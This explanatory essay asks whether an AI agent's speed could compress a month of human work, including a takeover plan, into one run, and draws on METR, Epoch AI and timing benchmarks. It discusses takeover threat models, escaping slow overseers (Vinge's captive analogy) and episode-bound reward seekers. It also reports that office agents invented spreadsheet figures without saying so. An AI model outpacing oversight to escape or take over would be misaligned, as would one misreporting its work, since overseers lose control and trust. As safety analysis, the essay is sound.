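# Can an AI agent's speed fit weeks of human work into one short run?

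## The argument and what counts as a short run

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by taking actions. Its core is a language model, which reads a description of the job, runs a command or sends a message, reads the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until the job ends. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A run is one continuous episode of this work, from start to shutdown, with one working memory. An instance is the copy of the model that carries out a run. Thousands of instances of one model can work on the same day, each on its own job.

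Agents already do some desk work several times faster than people. If that speed holds over large jobs, an agent might carry out in one run a plan that would take people a month or more. This matters most for takeover-scale plans, which, if they succeeded, would leave an AI system rather than people in control of the world's main decisions. The danger of such a plan depends partly on whether it takes one run or thousands.

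### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a kind of machine he called a speed superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom estimates that an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times the speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

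His figures seem to count calendar time. A four-hour afternoon times 10,000 is 40,000 hours, or about four and a half calendar years, which is a normal length for a doctorate. At 2,000 working hours a year, it is twenty years of full-time work. A mind that never sleeps or takes weekends off therefore has about four times as many working hours as an office worker, even if it thinks no faster.

Bostrom also remarked that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. At 10,000-fold speed, a friend's falling teacup would take hours to reach the carpet, long enough for the fast mind to read a couple of scientific papers, take a nap and order a new cup, though the cup would still be delivered at ordinary speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, records Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might partly cope by being very small or virtual. Sandberg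 (2018) argues that as computation speeds up, the people who are supposed to control it fall further behind, creating what he calls "cybernetic gaps".

*Superintelligence 5* also distinguishes working faster from having more workers. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Like the ten people, parallel copies of an agent add output without making any one copy faster. The argument about single runs depends on an instance being fast, because it concerns what one instance can do between its start and its shutdown.

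### The argument in four premises

Write *k* for the speed multiple, the number of times faster than a person that an agent does the same thinking or desk work. The argument then goes:

1. An agent thinks *k* times faster than a person.
2. Most of the plan is work that the agent does itself.
3. So the plan takes about 1/*k* of the time that people would need.
4. A run can last that long.

The plan can therefore fit into one run. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counts a month of human work as 167 hours. By this argument, an agent would finish that month of work in about 17 hours if *k* is 10 and in a little over three hours if *k* is 50.

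Two kinds of evidence bear on premise 1, and they may disagree. One compares how fast models produce tokens with how fast people think. The other compares how long agents and people take to complete the same whole task.

Premise 2 looks doubtful for ordinary work of this size. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's work on task length, writes in METR's January 2026 note that all the tasks in its main test suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long human tasks require collaboration. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* sets the threshold much lower, saying that most tasks over 16 human-hours are not fully self-contained. Both are informed judgements, and neither is backed by a count of tasks. The premise is most likely to hold for plans that an agent can carry out entirely on computers.

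The step to premise 3 works only if "most" means very nearly all. Suppose a tenth of a thirty-day plan is spent waiting for other people's replies, one after another. Those three days remain however large *k* becomes, and better planning can remove them only by overlapping or avoiding the waits. Premise 4 then depends on what ends a run, and on whether the run can continue through the waiting as well as the work.

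### Goals within one run and goals across runs

If the conclusion holds, it changes what a dangerous AI would have to be like. The usual argument for catastrophe assumes an AI with a single constant goal. The essay *AI agents have contextual utility functions* disputes that assumption but accepts most of the argument's other steps.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two AI safety writers, addresses the central disagreement. One of them, Matt, distinguishes two meanings of "goal-directed". A system may work towards one fixed goal in every context, or it may be able to pursue goals capably, but which goal it pursues, if any, depends on the context. Matt thinks that high capability implies only the second, and that the first is far more obviously dangerous. The other writer replies that context-dependent goals are unstable, because a capable agent that reflects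 on its own work will notice where its habits hold it back and start changing them.

Matt's distinction is reassuring if a takeover would take a long time. Two years of work spread over thousands of runs would need thousands of instances, with different users and tasks, to pursue the same outcome and pass the work along. A model whose goals depend on context wouldn't do that. But if the plan fits in one run, only one instance needs to keep the same goal from start to shutdown, and what the other instances do hardly matters.

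*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, another LessWrong post, draws the same distinction for models that pursue reward, the score that reinforces a model's behaviour in training. Such a model might care only about reward in the current episode, which corresponds roughly to a run, or about reward for every copy of itself. The post says the first kind is probably easier to control, since it would have to manage its dealings with other instances across episodes "or else take over on the episode". Among reward-seeking models in near-future systems, it tentatively puts 55% on this kind and 45% on the two wider-ranging kinds combined. The 55% estimate is less reassuring if an agent can fit more work into one episode.

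Even if the plan fits into one run, the pessimist still has to show that the instance has a goal a takeover would serve and that it considers such means at all. Matt imagines an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project and could hack into a server for more processors, but sees no reason to because its learned strategies don't extend that far. His partner answers that any genuinely novel six-month project has more than ten parts that are further from the AI's training than the hack is, so an AI that can handle those parts would also think of the hack. Matt has no refutation ready, but he later objects that what carries over from training depends heavily on how the system learns. The dialogue ends without settling the question.

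The goal also has to hold steady for the whole run. A run that does six months of human work in a few days may still contain about six months' worth of reasoning, with as many chances to drift or reconsider. Matt's partner uses this to cast doubt on safety measures, because a restraint trained into a model would have to keep working after six months on an impossible problem, even while it stood in the way of the solution. But that much reasoning could also weaken a plan to take over.

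### Four measures of a run's length

Whether a run is "short" depends on what one counts. Suppose an agent has to get quotes from three caterers for a conference and draft a contract with the best of them. It spends 20 minutes finding firms and writing to them, waits 26 hours for the last reply, and then spends 10 minutes comparing the offers and writing the draft. It reads and writes 90,000 tokens in total. The same job would take a competent office worker five hours of work.

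| Measure | What it counts | The caterer run | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Time on an ordinary clock, waits included | 26.5 hours | How long people have to notice and respond |
| Active time | Time in which the agent is computing or acting | 30 minutes | How fast the agent works |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | 90,000 | How much the agent must keep track of, and for how many steps its goal must hold |
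| Human-hours | Time that a skilled person would need for the same work | 5 hours | How large a plan the run gets through |

The agent's active time was a tenth of the office worker's. But the worker would also have had to wait for the caterers, and without stopping to sleep would have finished in 31 hours. The agent's total time, including waiting, was less than a fifth shorter than that.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built *MirrorCode* with METR. In this set of tests, an agent must rebuild an entire computer program without seeing its source code. The agent works in a sealed environment with no internet access or human help, so it never has to wait for anyone. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours of wall-clock time, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help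 would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week.

The human figure is an estimate with a very wide range, and Epoch AI did not time anyone on the job. Models have probably also seen these open-source programs in training, though Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs that had passed its screen for memorisation and failed on some that the screen had flagged. Even the best version of gotree failed one test out of 2,001. Gotree is still a fairly good example of a big job done in a short run, and it meets premise 2 because the set-up leaves the agent nothing to do but its own work.

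In the same tests, an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months, so the agent may have saved only a modest amount of calendar time, even without outside delays. The run would also have exceeded the time limit on Epoch AI's public leaderboard, which allows each attempt 7 days and 10 billion tokens.

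### Time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known figure for the length of AI work, is measured in human-hours, though readers often take it for wall-clock time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%.

To find an agent's 50% time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then gives the agent six independent runs at each task, each with a limit on tokens and on time. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, and finds the human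 time at which the curve crosses 50%.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Its own run will usually be much shorter. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, as they often write code in one go and have less to look up. At four times a person's speed, a 16-hour task would take the agent four hours. An agent can also run for far longer than its horizon, for example by working for days on a task that is too hard for it and then failing.

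The 16-hour figure comes from METR, which warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and using other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A plan of 167 human-hours is more than five times as long as any task in the suite. Horizons are also shorter outside software. Kwa estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a computer by looking at the screen, as it would have to on many websites.

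METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. This matters for premise 4, because a month-long plan may require a month-long horizon if each step depends on the results of the last, but not if the plan is made of many independent pieces. The horizon also doesn't give a value for *k*. METR doesn't publish how long its agents take, because the time varies too much with the company that hosts the model and how the agent is set up.

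## How fast a model thinks compared with a person

One way to test premise 1, that an agent thinks *k* times faster than a person, is to divide the rate at which a model produces text by the rate at which a person thinks. The model's rate is easy to measure. Most of the disagreement about *k* comes from the person's rate, which is much harder to measure.

### One token at a time

To write, a language model passes all the text so far through a stack of layers, each a large block of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a provider can't finish a text sooner by giving each half to a different machine. Each layer also needs the previous layer's output. A model's serial speed is therefore the number of complete passes it makes through its layers per second,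 at roughly one token per pass.

Some systems use speculative decoding to get more than one token from a pass. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the draft in one pass and keeps the tokens it accepts. The speedup depends on how predictable the text is. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers an optional module for this with its largest model, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

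Before an agent's model writes anything, it must also process its input, which can include everything that has happened in the run so far. In *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*, Epoch AI timed the wait before the first token for four models from 2026. The wait grew with input length, roughly in proportion for two Claude models and faster than that for two GPT-5.6 models. Providers can store and reuse some of this processing between steps, but writing speed alone still overstates how fast an agent works, especially late in a long run.

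### What limits the rate

Memory usually limits a model's speed more than arithmetic does. Every pass needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. On a GPU, the standard chip for AI work, the weights sit in separate memory and have to travel to the processor for each token. As a rule of thumb, *What will GPT-2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) divides the memory's bandwidth by the size of the model to estimate how many passes it can make per second. Nvidia's A100 chip can move 2,039 gigabytes a second. A model with 175 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 175 gigabytes, so it can make at most about 12 passes a second.

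Steinhardt estimates that spreading a model of this size over many chips could make it run at least 30 times faster. But the chips must then exchange results after every layer. Cerebras (2026), which makes a rival kind of chip, argues that each added GPU makes the exchange take longer and leaves less arithmetic for each chip to do, until adding more GPUs slows the model down. Cerebras has a commercial interest in this claim, but Steinhardt also expects newer GPUs to allow less spreading than older ones.

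Cerebras uses a whole silicon wafer as one chip, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the processing cores. It reports a total memory bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, nearly 7,000 times Steinhardt's figure for Nvidia's H100. A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras splits its layers in order across several wafers and passes only the intermediate results between them.

Providers also slow each user down on purpose. Moving the weights takes as long for one request as for a hundred, so providers process many requests together in a batch. This makes each token cheaper, but each user has to wait for the whole batch's arithmetic before getting the next token. AI companies now charge extra for faster service. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes them selling fast, priority, standard and batch versions of the same weights. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude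 Opus 4.6, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that it ran 2.5 times faster for six times the normal price.

A model's speed also depends on its size. Steinhardt timed a family of open models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The smallest produced about 31,800 tokens a minute and the largest about 1,800. Speed fell roughly as size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times larger would run about four times slower. Many recent models avoid part of this slowdown by using only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek's largest model, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time.

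### Speeds in 2026

At standard speed, several of the strongest models of mid-2026 wrote between 50 and 80 tokens a second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, and the comparable figure for DeepSeek's model is 78.1. Opus 5 also has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, or about 130 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

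Models run much faster on special chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, and up to 14 times faster than standard, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The service is a limited preview for selected customers, and both figures are maximums from companies selling it. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports an outside measurement of a different model, Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured it at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips, 23 times the speed of the median provider.

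Smaller models reached even higher speeds earlier. Willison recalls demonstrating Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, at 2,000 tokens a second in October 2024. Cerebras says it now serves leading open models at thousands of tokens a second.

An agent's work speeds up less than its writing does. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds on office work such as legal and financial documents, and the Ultrafast version finished 5.6 times faster. On very hard exam questions, where nearly all the time goes on generating text, it finished 6.9 times faster. If the writing ran 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time on the office work must have gone on something other than writing.

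### From tokens per second to *k*

Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens a second, or 39.6 words a second at three quarters of a word per token. Steinhardt assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, or 6.3 a second. The ratio of the model's speed to the person's, *k*, is therefore about 6.

The model's speed advantage of about 6 compares an hour of its work with an hour of a person's. A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week and a model can work all of them, which multiplies the advantage by 4.2, to about 26. The larger figure is right only for comparisons with calendar time. METR's month of 167 human-hours already excludes nights and weekends, so the right divisor is about 6, which shrinks the month to about 27 hours. Dividing a 30-day calendar month by 26 gives the same answer. Dividing 167 by 26 counts the nights and weekends twice and wrongly gives about six hours.

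The human rate is the weak part of this comparison. Steinhardt took his 380 words a minute from research on inner speech, which found that people think in flashes of words rather than whole sentences. Writing those flashes out as full sentences raises the rate to about 4,200 words a minute. He also gives 300 for reading and 160 for speech. He chose 380 because most of his figures lie between 300 and 400. The table shows *k* for several of these baselines, without the gain from never resting.

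| Human baseline | Words a minute | Opus 5, standard (52.8 tokens a second) | Opus 5, fast mode (about 132) | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (up to 750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought, spelled out in full sentences | 4,200 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Thought, in flashes of words | 380 | 6 | 16 | 89 |
| Speech | 160 | 15 | 37 | 211 |
| One word a second | 60 | 40 | 99 | 563 |

The highest value of *k* is nearly a thousand times the lowest. The choice of human baseline accounts for a factor of 70 and the choice of machine for a factor of 14.

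Which row is right probably depends on the work. When the text is the product, as with a report or a program, a person has to type every word, so the lower rows are fair or even generous to the person. When the agent is working out what to do, the top rows are more plausible. A person's two-word thought may do the same job as a full sentence of the model's reasoning, and if it does, a standard-speed model deliberates more slowly than a person. Steinhardt notes that models often write things a person would produce far more slowly, such as code, but that they are also wordy, so each word does less. He thinks further training could reduce the wordiness, but he isn't sure it could make models as concise as human thought.

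In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2025) measure human thought in bits rather than words. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They estimate that human thought and behaviour carry about 10 bits a second, even though the senses take in around a billion. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. They reach similar figures for other feats, including solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded.

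If 10 bits a second is equivalent to 120 words a minute, *k* is about 20 for Opus 5 at standard speed and 280 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast. But the estimate measures only the visible results of people's thinking, not the unspoken thought behind each keystroke, so it belongs with the lower rows of the table.

Estimates of a model's speed advantage depend heavily on the assumed human thinking rate, which isn't always stated. One online commenter calculated that a model generating 240 tokens a second, or 180 words, would work 1,000 times faster than a person. The commenter counts a person's week as 30 hours of intensive work, so a model that never rests works 5.6 times as many hours. Multiplying 180 by 5.6 gives about 1,000, which implies that a person thinks at one word a second, though the commenter doesn't mention a human rate. With Steinhardt's 380 words a minute for a person, the same model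 is about 160 times faster by the calendar and 28 times faster per hour worked.

### Fewer copies, each of them faster

In 2023 Steinhardt predicted that language models in 2030 would process words about five times as fast as people, with a 50% chance that the speed would be between half and 20 times that of a person. He calculated that five times human speed is about 42 tokens a second. Claude Opus 5 exceeded that speed in 2026.

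Steinhardt also argued that a provider could go much faster by running fewer copies. If it spreads each copy over more chips and accepts *c* times less total output, each copy can run about *c*² times faster. With *c* at 5, the chips that ran 125 copies at ordinary speed would run one copy 25 times faster and produce a fifth as much text overall. A model at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed. He thinks this works in theory for speed-ups of at least 100.

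Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the same formula in his 2024 essay *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He imagines the equivalent of 100 million automated AI researchers and says a company could raise their speed from about 5 to about 100 times that of a human by running only 1 million copies. Each copy could then do a year's work in a few days.

Steinhardt and Aschenbrenner assume different speeds for human thought, so they agree less than they seem to. Steinhardt uses 500 tokens a minute, while Aschenbrenner uses 100, which he calls a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute in April 2023, soon after its release, so Steinhardt judged it about as fast as a person. Aschenbrenner, starting from the same model's speed at release, put it at five times human speed. The AI researcher he describes as 100 times as fast as a person would be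 only 20 times as fast by Steinhardt's estimate.

Converting both claims into tokens removes the disagreement. Aschenbrenner's 100-fold speed is about 170 tokens a second, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast runs at more than four times that. Steinhardt's 125-fold speed is about 1,040 tokens a second, which Kimi K2.6 has almost reached on Cerebras chips. Models are therefore now served at roughly the speeds both men described as possible, but through different hardware rather than by trading total output for speed, as they had in mind. That trade also looks more expensive than Steinhardt's rule predicts. Under the rule, running 2.5 times faster should cut output by a factor of about 1.6, but Anthropic charged six times as much. Prices reflect what customers will pay as well as what the service costs, so this is weak evidence against the rule. Cost is a minor obstacle for the single-run argument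 in any case, since only one instance has to be fast.

### Clock speed is not thinking speed

Claims that AI should think millions of times faster than people usually start from the hardware. Synapses in the brain fire 1 to 100 times a second, while a modern GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second.

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objects that a single clock tick does nothing useful. An A100 chip takes about 30 ticks just to read from its nearest store of data. Its fastest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run one after the other. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, or about 28 million ticks, per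 token, which gives 50 tokens a second.

Erdil then compares the total amount of arithmetic. By common estimates, the brain does about as much as an H100 chip, using 20 watts to the chip's 700. That much arithmetic would be enough to run a language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that there is "no meaningful sense" in which today's models think faster than people. He also sees a trade-off between speed and quality, since GPT-4 ran more slowly than the weaker GPT-3.5. Measured in tokens per second, the weaker model would be the faster thinker.

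An engineer who works on AI chips replied that people could build hardware with a separate multiplier for every connection in a model. It might run a million times faster than a brain, but a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. When told that signals would take too long to cross such a large chip, the engineer proposed using thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but conceded that slower hardware shared among many users would earn far more money.

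Other critics said that a neuron's firing rate is no better a measure of useful thought than a clock tick is. Erdil agreed, and said this was why nobody should compare the two. Another critic pointed out that 50 tokens a second comes to 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. Erdil conceded that AI can think faster than people, and denied only that the gap was around ten-million-fold or that it remained once quality was also considered.

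His argument against the clock-speed comparison still seems right to me in its own terms, because no model described above comes anywhere near a million times human speed. His figure of 50 tokens a second also describes standard service in 2026 surprisingly well. But that figure applied to GPUs running efficiently, and wafer-sized chips have run at least 15 times faster.

At any given moment, there is a trade-off between speed and quality, but over time both have improved together. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it said wrote 1,000 tokens a second. Willison asked it and the slower regular version to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the regular version drew a much better one. But Claude Opus 5 is far more capable than the GPT-4 of April 2023 and writes about six times faster. Cerebras also says that GPT-5.6 Sol runs on its wafers with the same weights, precision and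 reasoning settings as the ordinary version. If so, customers pay more for the extra speed but don't lose quality.

A harder problem for premise 1 is that a model can lose its speed advantage by thinking for longer. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more time than the best human players to match them. If future agents solve the hardest parts of a plan by searching through many possibilities, they may be much faster than people at the easy parts but slower at the parts that decide the outcome.

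### How much faster generation could get

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks current speeds are far below what physics allows. His *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a Cerebras demonstration in which a model running at 1,500 tokens a second finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds, and lists ten ways to shorten that time. Some change the hardware, for instance by cooling chips harder and running them faster, or by building a model's weights permanently into the circuits. Others change the model, for instance by training it to reason in fewer words or by merging several layers into one. He also suggests a programming language designed for models, in which a whole program might take only a few tokens.

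With all of these together, he wouldn't be surprised if the task took about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold improvement, so a program could be ready before a message crossed the internet and back.

This is informed speculation, and Gwern presents it that way. The gains may not fully multiply, because several of them shrink the same computation. Many also produce a smaller or more specialised model, which brings back the trade-off between speed and quality. He expects that running ten copies at once and having another pick the best answer would recover some of the lost quality. A short program is also a favourable case, and a month of planning might not shrink by the same factor. His more basic point, that nothing in nature limits machines to the speed of human thought, is harder to dispute. Erdil's figure of 20 milliseconds per token doesn't contradict it, because that figure depends on the design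 of particular chips and models.

Gwern also argues that speed can make up for a lack of intelligence, especially against an opponent. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors with hardly any strategy, because it sees its opponent's hand start to move.

### The fast dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known argument that speed isn't enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-like mind that only ran faster "weakly superhuman". He thought a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, in ways he found hard to describe.

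As the example shows, *k* is only meaningful for work that both the model and the person can do. Steinhardt similarly says we should picture a fast model as a sped-up worker with an odd mix of skills, rather than as a sped-up person. Such a worker might get through most of a plan in an hour and never finish the rest. On a task far beyond its time horizon, an agent that writes faster may only fail sooner.

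Vinge still didn't think weak superhumanity was safe. In the same essay, he imagined being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than he did. He was sure that within a few years of his own time he could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. His captors would have only a couple of minutes to notice. An agent may therefore not need any insight that people lack to carry out a plan as large as a takeover, so long as every step is within its abilities.

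Extra speed can also help an agent achieve more, because it leaves time for more attempts. This works well when the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one, as it can by running tests on code. It works badly for an email to a suspicious official, because the agent gets one reply and can't take the first message back.

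## How much sooner agents finish whole tasks

Dividing token speeds by guesses about the speed of human thought gave values of *k* from 0.6 to 563. Timing people and agents on the same job avoids this guesswork and includes steps that writing speed leaves out, such as opening files, reading screens and redoing work that went wrong.

### Office tasks, timed side by side

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford gave people and AI agents the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 freelancers with professional experience in the relevant skill, three for each task, and let them use any software they liked. A tool recorded the freelancers' keystrokes, clicks and screens. The four agent set-ups, all from mid-2025, were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with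 each of two models.

On the tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. An agent did an hour of a person's work in seven minutes, which makes *k* about 8.5. The recordings cover only the time people spent working, so this figure is comparable to the 6 that Claude Opus 5's token speed gives per hour worked, not the 26 it gives per hour of calendar time.

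The agents did worse work, though, with success rates 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. Some of the failures were hard to spot. Agents that couldn't read scanned bills, for example, made up plausible amounts and entered them in the spreadsheet without mentioning it. The 8.5-times speedup leaves out all such failures, so it leans towards work that suits agents. When the Manus agent failed a data analysis task because it couldn't navigate the folders, Wang and colleagues had a person gather the files first and let the agent do the rest. Together they finished 68.7% sooner than a person working alone, or 3.2 times as fast.

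### Why agents finish sooner

A task takes as long as the number of actions in it multiplied by the average time per action. So *k* splits into two factors:

*k* = (person's actions ÷ agent's actions) × (person's time per action ÷ agent's time per action)

The agents in this comparison took 96.4% fewer actions than people on the tasks that both completed, or about 28 times fewer. If each action had been as quick as a person's, *k* would have been about 28. It was 8.5, so each agent action took more than three times as long as a human one. Wang and colleagues warn that they logged people's actions in finer pieces, so one action might be typing a short phrase for a person but typing an entire file for an agent. This exaggerates the gaps in both the number of actions and the time per action, but it doesn't change *k*.

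Agents save time by working through programs. They used them in 93.8% of cases, even for slides and logos, where people mostly used visual tools. A person who cleans a spreadsheet by hand goes through it row by row, while an agent writes a short script that cleans every row at once. A good programmer could do the same, and some of the freelancers did write programs. This part of the gain comes from the method, so an agent would keep it even if it thought no faster than a person.

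METR also attributes agents' speed on software tasks mainly to their taking fewer actions, but it adds that many agents write code much faster than engineers do. METR's human times probably overstate the agents' advantage, because its contractors have less background for each task than someone who does that work every day. Kwa says in METR's January note that top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired. He also mentions an opposite bias, since METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them as evidence that a task is long would raise the human times.

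Even when an agent's work is mostly clicking and typing, generating text faster shortens only part of the task. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. On OSWorld, a standard set of tasks, Claude Opus 5 at its low reasoning setting took 86 seconds and generated 1,795 tokens per task. At its standard speed of 52.8 tokens a second, generating those tokens takes about 34 seconds. The other 52 seconds went to things like processing screenshots, carrying out actions and waiting for the screen to change. If the model generated text ten times faster and nothing else changed, the task would still take about 55 seconds.

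The fastest agents in these tests saved time by generating fewer tokens rather than by generating them faster. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, often issues several actions in one reply. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted it to one action per reply, its score stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, moving from low to medium reasoning raised output from about 1,600 to 4,100 tokens per task but cut time from 492 to 268 seconds, because the model stopped repeating actions that didn't work.

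Aggarwal and colleagues also sped up the computer, cutting the time it takes to carry out an action and return a screenshot from two or three seconds to 28 milliseconds or less. GPT-6 Astra then took longer per task, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5. In one case it opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, and asked for a second one 5.8 seconds later. The longer delay had been giving programs time to respond. Training on faster computers might fix this, but for now faster steps don't always make the whole task faster.

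### Work that people do faster

An agent can save actions only if it can safely do several things before checking the result. If it must check after every step, the first factor in the formula shrinks towards 1 and the second, which favours people, dominates.

Agents were slower than people on ordinary websites when *ClawBench* (2026) tested them on 153 everyday online tasks. People took a median of 266 seconds, while an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 593 and one running Qwen 3.5 took 621, so *k* was below a half for both. In 17% of its runs, the Sonnet agent reached the 30-minute limit without completing the task. Both models are older than those that Aggarwal and colleagues found fastest, so the gap may have narrowed since.

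Agents may have a larger speed advantage on longer computer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) divides its tasks by the estimated time for a skilled user: under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on 52 of these tasks, and at high reasoning it averaged about 15 minutes per task and scored 75%. If that average holds for the middle group, the agent was two to eight times faster than a person. This is a loose estimate, because it doesn't compare times task by task and the average includes failed runs. The longest tasks were also the hardest for agents, with 76.3% of those that take a person more than two hours rated hard for them.

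The clearest case against a high *k* comes from tasks that keep changing while the agent thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 web tasks and 20 games of this kind. In one, the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in another it steers a moving snake towards apples. The agent gets a new screenshot at most once a second.

Tang and colleagues ran six models under three clocks. The wall clock keeps the auction or game running while the model answers. The paused clock stops it until the model acts, so thinking uses up no time. The token clock advances it by one second for every 64 tokens the model generates. It therefore counts the delay from long deliberation but not delays from slow hardware, networks and queues.

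| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused, but only 14% with it running. Extra reasoning raised both models' scores when thinking time didn't count and lowered them when it did. In a board game with a ten-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking its coordinates for 12.5 seconds and lost its turn.

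At high effort, Opus 5 lost 40 points when the time to generate its tokens was counted and another 16 when it ran on the real clock, so most of the loss came from thinking at length. At low effort, it lost 18 points from token time and 26 more on the real clock. The real clock also counts the time to process each screenshot, any wait at the provider and network delay, none of which shorter reasoning would remove.

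Tang and colleagues also varied the token clock, which gives a rough idea of how much faster writing would help. At low effort, Opus 5 completed 30% of tasks at 32 tokens a second, 44% at 64, 56% at 128 and 62% when tokens took no time. Even then it failed more than a third of the tasks, and each doubling of speed had helped less than the one before. Deciding faster didn't guarantee better results either. On the wall clock, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, a model built for live conversation, took 1.6 seconds per decision at low effort and completed about 15% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra took 3.3 seconds and completed 42%.

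Tang and colleagues then gave the tasks to 27 people recruited online. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People won 72% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. On the web tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra at high effort succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' ability to take in detailed instructions and unfamiliar rules quickly. But the participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, so slow reading can't be the whole explanation. They were also new to these tasks, and someone who books cruises professionally would probably do better.

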